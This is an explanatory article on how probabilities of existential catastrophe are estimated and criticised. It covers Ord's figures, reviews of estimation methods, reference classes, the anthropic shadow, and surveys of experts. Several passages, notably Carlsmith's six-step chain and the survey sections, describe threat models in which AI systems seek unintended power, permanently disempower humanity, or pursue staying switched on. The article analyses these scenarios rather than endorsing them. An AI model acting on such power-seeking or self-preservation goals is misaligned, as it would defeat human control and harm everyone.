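# Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe: methods and their critics

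## What an existential risk probability claims, and how the published ones were made

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or another event that permanently and drastically shrinks its prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. No such event has happened, but philosophers, scientists and forecasters publish probabilities for one, and officials, donors and journalists repeat them. Perhaps the best-known figures come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. It put the chance of one caused by unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning roughly AI that pursues goals at odds with human ones, at one in ten. The figure for engineered pandemics was one in thirty, and the figures for nuclear war and climate change were one in a thousand each.

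Ord offered these as personal best guesses, asked readers not to take them as completely objective, and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He explained the AI figure in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He saw about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future, which multiply to 10%. A reader who accepts the 20% but thinks such AI is almost certain this century should instead end up near 20%. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, that nuclear risk had risen and that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, but that none of the rounded figures had moved far.

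### Outcome, deadline and response

A probability such as one in six means little unless its author specifies what counts as an existential catastrophe, what period the estimate covers, and what they assume people will do about the danger during that period.

Ord counts unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia alongside extinction, so one in six is not the probability that everyone dies, though it is often reported that way. The article *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023) uses "human extinction" in its headline and Ord's own term, "existential catastrophe", in its first paragraph. The topic list for the 80,000 Hours interview also describes the AI figure as an estimate of human extinction. Other writers deliberately use different definitions. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*,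 uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), treats existential catastrophe as roughly synonymous with global catastrophe, and in GCRI's *Book Review* of *The Precipice* he faults Ord for dwelling on only the most extreme scenarios. Ord's AI figure is also somewhat vague. The book concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but also mentions a slow slide into an AI-run future and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. Its table has a single line for AI, so a reader cannot tell how much of this the one in ten covers.

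Deadlines cause as much confusion, so a probability has to come with the period it covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, took the remark as a sign that "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, had gone mainstream. Ord's AI figure is also 10%, but over a century and for a wider set of outcomes. If the danger were the same every year, 10% a century would be about 1% a decade, and 10% a decade would be about 65% a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The danger need not be constant, though, and someone who expects nearly all of it in the next ten years could hold figures close to both. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changes the period of Hubinger's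 estimate, first quoting "within the next decade" and soon afterwards restating it as "by 2030", which is less than half as long.

People who publish estimates usually don't say how they expect humanity to respond to the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, generally read published estimates as assuming "business as usual", with people working to reduce a risk about as hard as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, though they add that economic development can also make global systems more fragile. Ord's figures in *The Precipice* instead allow for people taking the risks more seriously as those risks grow, and he wrote that the figures would have been substantially higher under business as usual. A frightening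 estimate may also prove wrong because it prompts people to reduce the risk. In a 2024 talk, Ord distinguished two reasons an estimate can fall. Cuts in emissions lowered the risk from climate change, while better evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon showed that the risk had been lower than scientists feared.

A probability can describe either a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is how often an event occurs in a long series of similar cases, so a geologist can estimate one for eruptions by counting them and dividing by the number of years. A degree of belief, or subjective probability, starts from a prior figure and is updated on evidence using Bayes' theorem. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and sees evidence that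 is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true moves to odds of 2 to 9, about 18%. Ord's figures are subjective probabilities, as are most in this field, although specialists in public health often prefer frequencies. When there is little evidence, the final figure stays close to the prior, so it depends heavily on how the prior was chosen. Whether governments should act on such probabilities is a separate dispute.

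### Ten methods, none of them best

Beard and colleagues' review in the journal *Futures* collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and examined how people had arrived at the numbers. The review used "existential risk" very broadly to cover extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe that writers commonly associate with these, so the claims do not all concern the same outcome.

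Each method was rated from very low to high on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence, which depends on whether it draws on a wide range of expertise, turns that expertise into a judgement in a suitable way, and can absorb new information. Uncertainty covers whether assessors can state how confident they are, whether the method ignores or compounds sources of error, and whether it helps against bias. Accessibility is how much time and skill the method demands from the small research groups typical of the field. Utility is how credible the method is to scientists and others, and how useful it is for choosing policies.

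| Method | How it yields a probability | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasons from general facts, such as humanity's place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projects the record of past events, or multiplies a short chain of steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Traces a failure back through "and" and "or" branches | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
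| Bayesian networks | Links causes by conditional probabilities and updates them together | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Applies an existing climate, epidemic or asteroid model to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person judges | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages many judgements or takes the median | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
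| Weighted aggregation | Gives more weight to people with better test results or track records | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Trains or questions experts more carefully, or has them revise after discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Reads the probability off the price of a bet | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every row has at least one "low". The three strongest methods overall are Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and structured elicitation (the review calls it "enhanced solicitation"), and all three score low or very low on accessibility. A Bayesian network can represent causes that depend on one another, which a fault tree handles badly, but its builder must supply a probability for every such dependence, which takes close knowledge of the whole system. Beard and colleagues found nobody who had used one to estimate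 existential risk directly. Large climate or epidemic models draw on years of specialist work, but their builders mostly did not design them for catastrophes, and an outsider who adjusts one may make it less reliable. Structured elicitation needs a willing panel of suitable experts and someone who can run the process.

Analytical arguments are among the easiest methods to use. The most famous is the doomsday argument, which treats a person alive now as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Such a person is unlikely to be among the first few per cent, so the number of people still to come is probably not enormous. Depending on the version and its assumptions, estimates range from a chance below 2.5% that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it dies out within the next century. Beard and colleagues still consider such arguments useful for setting a prior.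 Toy models are clear, but their results depend heavily on the modeller's judgement. Two estimates of the pandemic risk from laboratory research on influenza used the same model and differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

The review's most important finding about AI estimates is that every source that discussed AI relied at least partly on the opinion of the author or of others, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. The same was true of 45% of all 66 sources. One of the AI sources used a fault tree, so a formal structure does not remove the need to judge what goes into it. Larger surveys of AI researchers and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came after the review. They also collect opinion, though more carefully.

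Beard and colleagues complain that few of the people who published estimates mentioned any training in judging their own uncertainty or said how unsure they were. Some laid out a good deal of evidence and then gave a figure without any method connecting the two. Beard and colleagues do not object to expert judgement itself, which other sciences use successfully, and they think a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to estimate their own uncertainty reliably. A well-known name also helps a figure spread. According to the review, people often agree more readily on one known individual's judgement than on a collective judgement that includes it.

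Researchers in the field also kept citing weak estimates when better ones existed. The review gives the example of an estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt. Existential risk scholars cite it widely, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Beard and colleagues attribute the failure to report uncertainty and reasoning mainly to concern for reputation, because authors who admit uncertainty look less credible and those who show their reasoning invite others to find mistakes in it.

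They therefore recommend that researchers choose a method to suit their resources and purpose, and make much more use of structured elicitation. They suggest starting with AI, because unstructured surveys had dominated there. They also point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, as a model, because it reports how likely something is separately from how confident it is in that judgment. This practice would let readers tell whether a 10% estimate rests on decades of data or on a hunch.

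The three authors describe the ratings as informal judgements, and they flagged several of the "medium" scores as less certain. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), an earlier working paper by two of them, rated extrapolation from data high for rigour, where the later review rated it low. It also rated individual opinion high for its ability to handle uncertainty, where the later review rated it very low. The two papers word their criteria a little differently, but hardly enough to explain these changes. It seems safest to use the table as a guide to what can go wrong with each method, and to put little weight on a one-step gap between two rows.

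The main earlier evaluation, Tonn and Stiefel's *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013), compared seven methods and argued that no existing estimate of a high extinction risk rested on a rigorous methodology suited to the task. It recommended combining methods, with a panel of experts studying all the results before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues disagree with this recommendation. They think it would merge quite different approaches, lose some of their insights and introduce new bias. They also think it would cost more and might discourage researchers from doing the studies.

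### Baum's reply

Baum answered the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). The first point of the reply is that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without estimating severity as well. Beard and colleagues had set severity aside and looked only at methods for estimating how likely a threat is to occur. But a nuclear war or an asteroid impact is not an existential catastrophe by definition. It becomes one only if the harm passes some threshold, and that depends heavily on how the survivors cope. Baum writes this as a product:

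P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability that the initial event occurs, and P₂ is the probability that its severity reaches the threshold if it does. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening this century and a 5% chance of crossing the threshold if it happens. The probability that it causes an existential catastrophe is then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%, so quoting the 2% as the existential risk would overstate it by a factor of twenty.

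Records of accidents and crises can inform P₁, but P₂ requires an account of food, government and recovery after a disaster larger than any on record. It is also unclear where the threshold lies, for example whether the collapse of every state and the death of 99% of people would meet it. If two analysts both put P₁ at 2% but answer such questions differently, and so put P₂ at 1% and 20%, their results are 0.02% and 0.4%. Baum adds that the simple product is problematic when catastrophes unfold at different speeds or overlap, since the chance of recovering from one may depend on whether another is under way.

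Baum's second point is the pattern in the table, that methods that are easier to use tend to give poorer results. The third is that decisions about risk only sometimes require a probability, and that analysts should begin from decisions somebody actually faces. A cheap safeguard that clearly reduces a danger may be worth having whether the probability of that danger is 1% or 3%. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* describes the institute's practice as a middle course, in which its analysts quantify a risk only when they have a sufficiently rigorous basis.

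Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed and raised three issues for further thought. One is that "existential catastrophe" can be a normative term, carrying a judgement about what is good. Extinction is a matter of fact, but whether a stable but oppressive world society has lost humanity's potential depends partly on one's values. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore give different probabilities. This makes Baum's threshold harder to set, because more evidence about severity would not settle where it lies in such cases.

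They accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility but held that the field could easily improve on both. The two positions are more compatible than they may seem, because Baum's trade-off applies to methods that people carry out well, and many published estimates fell short of what their own method allowed. Writing down one's assumptions and degree of confidence, for example, takes very little effort.

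Their last concern was context, which Rowe and Beard had treated at more length in 2018. They distinguish three uses for a figure. Prediction requires accuracy, but setting priorities may only require knowing which of two risks is larger, and coordinating different groups may only require a bound that everyone accepts. Some figures have even less to do with managing the risk. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change used a probability of human extinction to help set a discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits against present ones. Rowe and Beard warn that people can easily misapply such a figure by later using it to divide money between risks without checking whether it suits that purpose.

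## Basing a probability on past events or a model

To make a first estimate of a risk, insurers and engineers usually take a set of similar past cases (the reference class) and calculate the share that went wrong (the base rate). No existential catastrophe is on record, so analysts either count smaller events and extrapolate, or split the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each.

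### One event, many classes

Choosing a reference class is hard even for everyday risks. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman will die within ten years. She smokes, runs marathons and lives in Glasgow, and death rates differ between these groups. The insurer can find each group's rate in the records but can't tell from them which rate applies to her. Narrowing the class until it contains only her doesn't help, because it then has no deaths to count.

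Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that it affects people who interpret probabilities as degrees of belief as well as those who interpret them as frequencies. They still have to decide which facts about the woman to base the belief on, and a theory that permits any consistent answer avoids the problem only because it gives no guidance.

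This is a small problem for insurers because their candidate classes give similar estimates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a different choice of past data might change an estimate of car accident risk by 20%. The choice matters far more when the event has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for short records, gives the chance of a failure next time as (failures + 1) ÷ (cases + 2). If advanced AI is compared with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, there are two cases and no extinctions, and the formula gives 1/4. If it is compared with a hundred important inventions, the formula gives 1/102, or about 1%.

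### From small disasters to large ones

Asteroid impacts are about the best case for extrapolation. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and the frequency of impacts falls regularly as their energy increases. Physics also helps them estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts that large without having seen one. But that frequency doesn't account for attempts to deflect the asteroid, and the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would succeed.

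The same essay applies the method to terrorism to show how it can fail. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that deaths followed a power law, in which the chance of an attack killing at least *x* people falls in proportion to a fixed power of *x*. Extrapolating this power law to the whole human race gives a chance of extinction by terrorism of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The data span three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the curve would cut the result by a factor of 1,000 or more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 0.5 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 10^3.5, or about 3,000.

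The shape of the curve is an assumption. Beard and colleagues report that analysts have modelled deaths from biological attacks with power laws, but deaths from influenza pandemics with an exponential curve, which makes extreme outcomes much rarer. They also quote a researcher who compared two estimates for a severe solar storm and could only place the probability "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

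### The classes proposed for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three reference classes proposed for an AI catastrophe: extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They reject all three because none bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

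The objection looks strong when the past events are accidents. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. How often people contained past accidents is therefore weak evidence of whether they would contain such a system. Industrial transformations are evidence of how quickly economies and governments adapt, but none of them involved machines that made their own plans.

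Species extinctions are more interesting, because one can narrow the class to species that came up against a more intelligent one. Chimpanzees now depend on human decisions for their survival, and some writers infer that humans would depend on a superintelligent AI in the same way. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people will shape many features of the AI they build. Someone who wanted a base rate from this class would have to decide how much each difference matters, and couldn't work that out from the class itself.

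Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, had earlier defended using base rates for events that seem unique. His example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, was the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left before, but a forecaster could use the base rate for failed negotiations, for countries withdrawing from international agreements, or for forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past events is a matter of degree, but they consider AI extinction far less similar to past events than even the most unusual cases Tetlock discusses.

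Tetlock's point refutes the claim that an unprecedented event has no reference class, but it is less help in finding a usable probability for AI. The reference classes for Greece all contain finished cases involving governments, creditors and currencies, which would also decide the outcome in Greece. No class proposed for AI contains a case of people trying to control something more capable than themselves.

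*Big Bang, Low Bar*, published in 2023, makes a more practical argument by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned that it might fail. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, so the paper treats the lack of objective probabilities for AI as a difference of degree. It argues that people have to work with rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair reason to use a poor estimate when there is no better one, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

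### The anthropic shadow

Historical records may also mislead in a way that further research cannot correct, because observers cannot find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. Researchers call this limitation the anthropic shadow, where "anthropic" refers to the effects of being an observer.

Suppose an event would end all complex life, and its chance in each of ten past periods was either 1% or 50%. The probability that all ten periods pass without the event is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, at the lower rate and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.1%, at the higher. Ordinary Bayesian updating would therefore treat the event's absence as evidence for the lower rate, by a factor of about 900. But any observer will find that the event has not happened, whichever rate is true. If that makes its absence worthless as evidence, the rate could be high despite a long history without the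 event, and estimates that treat this history as evidence of a low rate would then be too low.

This problem affected the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American particle accelerator. Physicists had argued that the collider was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout nature without destroying planets or stars. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) recount in *Probing the Improbable* that the machine had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, since all observers would find that their own planet had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect using a model of when planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

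Philosophers dispute whether the shadow biases estimates. Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that it does not. A common illustration of this view is a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and survives. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way, the factor of 900 applies again and a quiet past supports a low rate. Geological data cannot settle the dispute, because it is about what the data are evidence for.

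The anthropic shadow mainly affects the record of events severe enough to have removed the observers, so it hardly biases the count of small asteroid impacts. Its effect is less clear for natural pandemics. Beard and colleagues cite David Manheim's conclusion that selection effects leave significant uncertainty about how past patterns relate to present risk. They also cite Gordon Woo's suggestion that analysts study near misses, because a short record tends to under-represent very rare events.

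### Multiplying a chain of steps

When no past event is similar enough to base an estimate on, an analyst can break a path to catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Each probability after the first has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

Estimates can differ widely even when the chain is short. Beard and colleagues found that the two estimates for a laboratory pandemic were more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Both came from a model with only two steps, an infection acquired in the laboratory and a failure of biosecurity. Two analysts who differ by a factor of about 3,000 on each step will end up that far apart.

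Carlsmith produced the best-known chain for AI while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It covers the period to 2070 and includes only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power their designers did not intend them to have.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
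| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

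Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on these numbers. When he put in low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Such variation is hard to avoid when the steps' probabilities are multiplied together. Six steps at 0.7 each give 11.8%, and six at 0.5 give 1.6%. Few people could say with much confidence whether 0.7 or 0.5 better describes their view of a step like these, yet choosing one over the other for all six changes the total more than sevenfold.

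Some critics argue that long chains are biased as well as unstable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, makes this case in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He argues that people like to look reasonably uncertain about each step, which pushes a six-step answer towards 1 in 64 and a three-step answer towards 1 in 8, whatever the subject. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

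The standard example is from 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later accepted that his estimate was far too low. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since whatever helped a candidate through the early stages would probably help in the later ones.

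Correlation between steps can have a very large effect. Suppose there is an even chance that some hidden factor makes each of six steps 90% likely, and an even chance that it makes each of them 10% likely. Each step, taken alone, has a probability of 50%, and multiplying these gives 1.6%. The correct probability of all six happening is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%. Someone who conditioned properly would raise the second step to 82% once the first came true, and the later steps higher still. Multiplication is valid when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by the time they reached the later ones.

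Carlsmith had listed this danger in his report and added a version with only three steps (65%, 35% and 20%), which also comes to about 5%. The agreement offers little reassurance, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Soares gave 77% on the three-step version and 69% when he filled in all six steps, and took the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the bias. He also proposed multiplying the probabilities of the conditions needed for survival. If humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give it a 22.5% chance of surviving.

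Carlsmith replied, in comments printed alongside, that humanity would still have some chance of survival if one of the three were missing. He argued that some claims really do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, and that the skill is in finding the divisions an argument actually has. This seems right, and it means that counting steps cannot show whether an estimate is too low. That depends on whether each step is necessary and how strongly it depends on the others. Carlsmith conceded that he was thinking of revising his probability for the step from a trillion dollars of damage to full disempowerment, because worlds with that much damage might be much more likely to reach full disempowerment. Raising that step alone from 40% to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

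In May 2022, thirteen months after he released the report, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gave only the new total, so readers cannot tell which steps he had changed. Someone who now treats the first two steps as certain, and keeps his original estimates for the rest, would get 9.9%.

In a later essay, Carlsmith explained why he had come to give less weight to his gut feeling, which was more sceptical than his explicit reasoning. New language models kept surprising him at a gut level, even though he had expected rapid progress in the abstract. He also noted that, under probability theory, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. A person who puts the probability at 5% but fully expects to put it at 10% after seeing the next few AI systems should raise it now.

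### "Dissolving" AI risk

One way to handle uncertainty about every step is to simulate it. For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on steps like Carlsmith's. The calculation assumed that advanced AI would be invented, had no 2070 deadline, and counted only catastrophes from AI that had escaped human control. A computer then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers.

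Multiplying the survey's central answers without accounting for uncertainty gave 18.7%, whereas Bates's headline figure from the simulation was 1.6%. About half of the synthetic forecasts fell below 3%, while around one in twenty reached 50% or more. The spread is lopsided because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers cannot raise it again, since no probability exceeds 100%.

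The mechanism is real, but the headline figure of 1.6% depends heavily on the choice of average. It is a geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds from *n* forecasts and takes the *n*th root. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 2%. But the chance that the catastrophe happens is half of 0.1% plus half of 30%, or about 15%, which is the figure the person should use for a bet. Geometric means can be useful for pooling different people's forecasts, but they do not give the overall probability when one person is unsure which risk level is correct. Bates acknowledged that the simple mean of the simulations stayed roughly in line with the Future Fund's own estimate of 15%.

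The method came from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations when calculations suggest there should be many. The analogy with AI is weaker than it looks because the two cases average different quantities. The average number of civilisations can be a very poor guide to whether any exist. If none and ten billion are equally likely, the average is five billion, yet there is an even chance that no civilisation exists. For AI, the quantity being averaged is already the probability of a single event, so its average is the probability of that event.

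Drawing the probability of each step from a different person also loses the correlation between steps. A respondent who expects alignment to be hard may, for the same reasons, expect failures to be hard to contain, but the simulation mixes that person's answers with those of people who expect neither. Carlsmith noticed the same limitation when he tried sampling from ranges for his own steps. Bates's more lasting point is that a single central figure can hide a wide spread, and that it may be worth finding out which steps separate the low forecasts from the high ones. In the survey, the step that best separated them was whether a misaligned AI could grow powerful enough to disempower humanity.

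### Allowing for a mistaken argument

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord and colleagues proposed a correction. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula, which covers the case where the argument is flawed, is then one in a million, and the first half adds only about one in a billion. The corrected risk is about a thousand times the reported one.

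A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

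Longer arguments are more likely to contain such errors. One analysis for RHIC used around 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a disaster from "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme case, in which a physicist speaking about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify such a small probability on its own.

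Ord and colleagues are right that correcting for unknown errors nearly always raises an estimate of one in a billion. An error might just as easily make the true risk lower, but it could be lower by at most one in a billion, while it could be higher by far more. They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to end the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

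P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, is harder to estimate, and few people would claim to have a good value for it. Analysts can make it matter less by adding independent arguments. The main study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate could not lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

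Estimates for AI differ because they are neither tiny nor close to certain. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's original 5% if his argument is sound but sees a 30% chance that it is badly flawed. If the risk given a flaw is 1%, the corrected figure is 3.8%. If the risk given a flaw is 30%, the corrected figure is 12.5%. The correction can lower or raise the estimate, and its size depends on a judgement about AI that is not part of the six steps.

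## Asking experts and forecasters for a probability

Carlsmith supplied all the probabilities in his chain himself. Asking many people makes the result depend less on one person's mood or reputation, but the organiser has to decide whom to ask, how they should answer, whether they should discuss the question, and how to combine their answers. Some of these decisions affect the result far more than one might expect.

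### Whom to ask

In the largest survey on the subject, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question had no deadline and covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

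Other respondents saw a version that named a cause, humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This is odd because losing control is only one way AI could lead to such an outcome, so that version cannot be more likely than the outcome in general. Naming the cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version added a deadline of 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

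Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply. Critics object that people who already worry about AI are more likely to answer questions about it, which would push the estimates up. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggest that career choice could also push researchers' estimates down, presumably because people who expect AI to end badly are less likely to build it.

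A smaller survey shows how much non-response could affect the results. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The share among everyone emailed could range from about 8%, if no non-respondents agreed, to about 98%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the replies alone are not enough to narrow the range.

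To find out why experts disagree, Field asked them how much they agreed with nine statements, instead of asking for probabilities, and how well they knew certain technical terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

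Field infers that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who are already worried may be more likely to look for the research, and the sample included safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the study. Respondents also read one of four short texts, one of which was a news article used as a control, and Field found no clear effect on their views. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need more information, because respondents read for only a few minutes.

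People who have sought out the subject give much higher figures. When Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in 2021, the 44 who replied gave a median of 30%, though for a looser outcome, a future much worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares had co-written and was there to present. They used the wording that had produced 5% among researchers, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded and had them choose from seven ranges instead of writing in a number.

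The median answer among the 89 people who completed both polls was in the 40–60% range before the talk and the 60–80% range an hour later, although 61% did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved up, and none moved down. Two of the ten who called themselves experts moved down, and none moved up. Self-selection, the added assumption, the ranges and more than two years of AI progress could all have contributed to the tenfold gap between this audience and the researchers, and their effects cannot be separated with these data. The poll is very weak evidence about the risk itself, but it suggests that an organiser could get a high figure by choosing the right audience.

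### Percentages or odds

The lowest range on the Harvard form was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at 4% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at one in a billion. An earlier survey of AI researchers, in 2022, instead required respondents to divide 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Anyone who thought the worst outcome had a one in a million chance had to enter 0.0001% and reduce the other answers to fit.

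The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, found an effect of this kind when it surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison with the tournament. When they answered in percentages, their median for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

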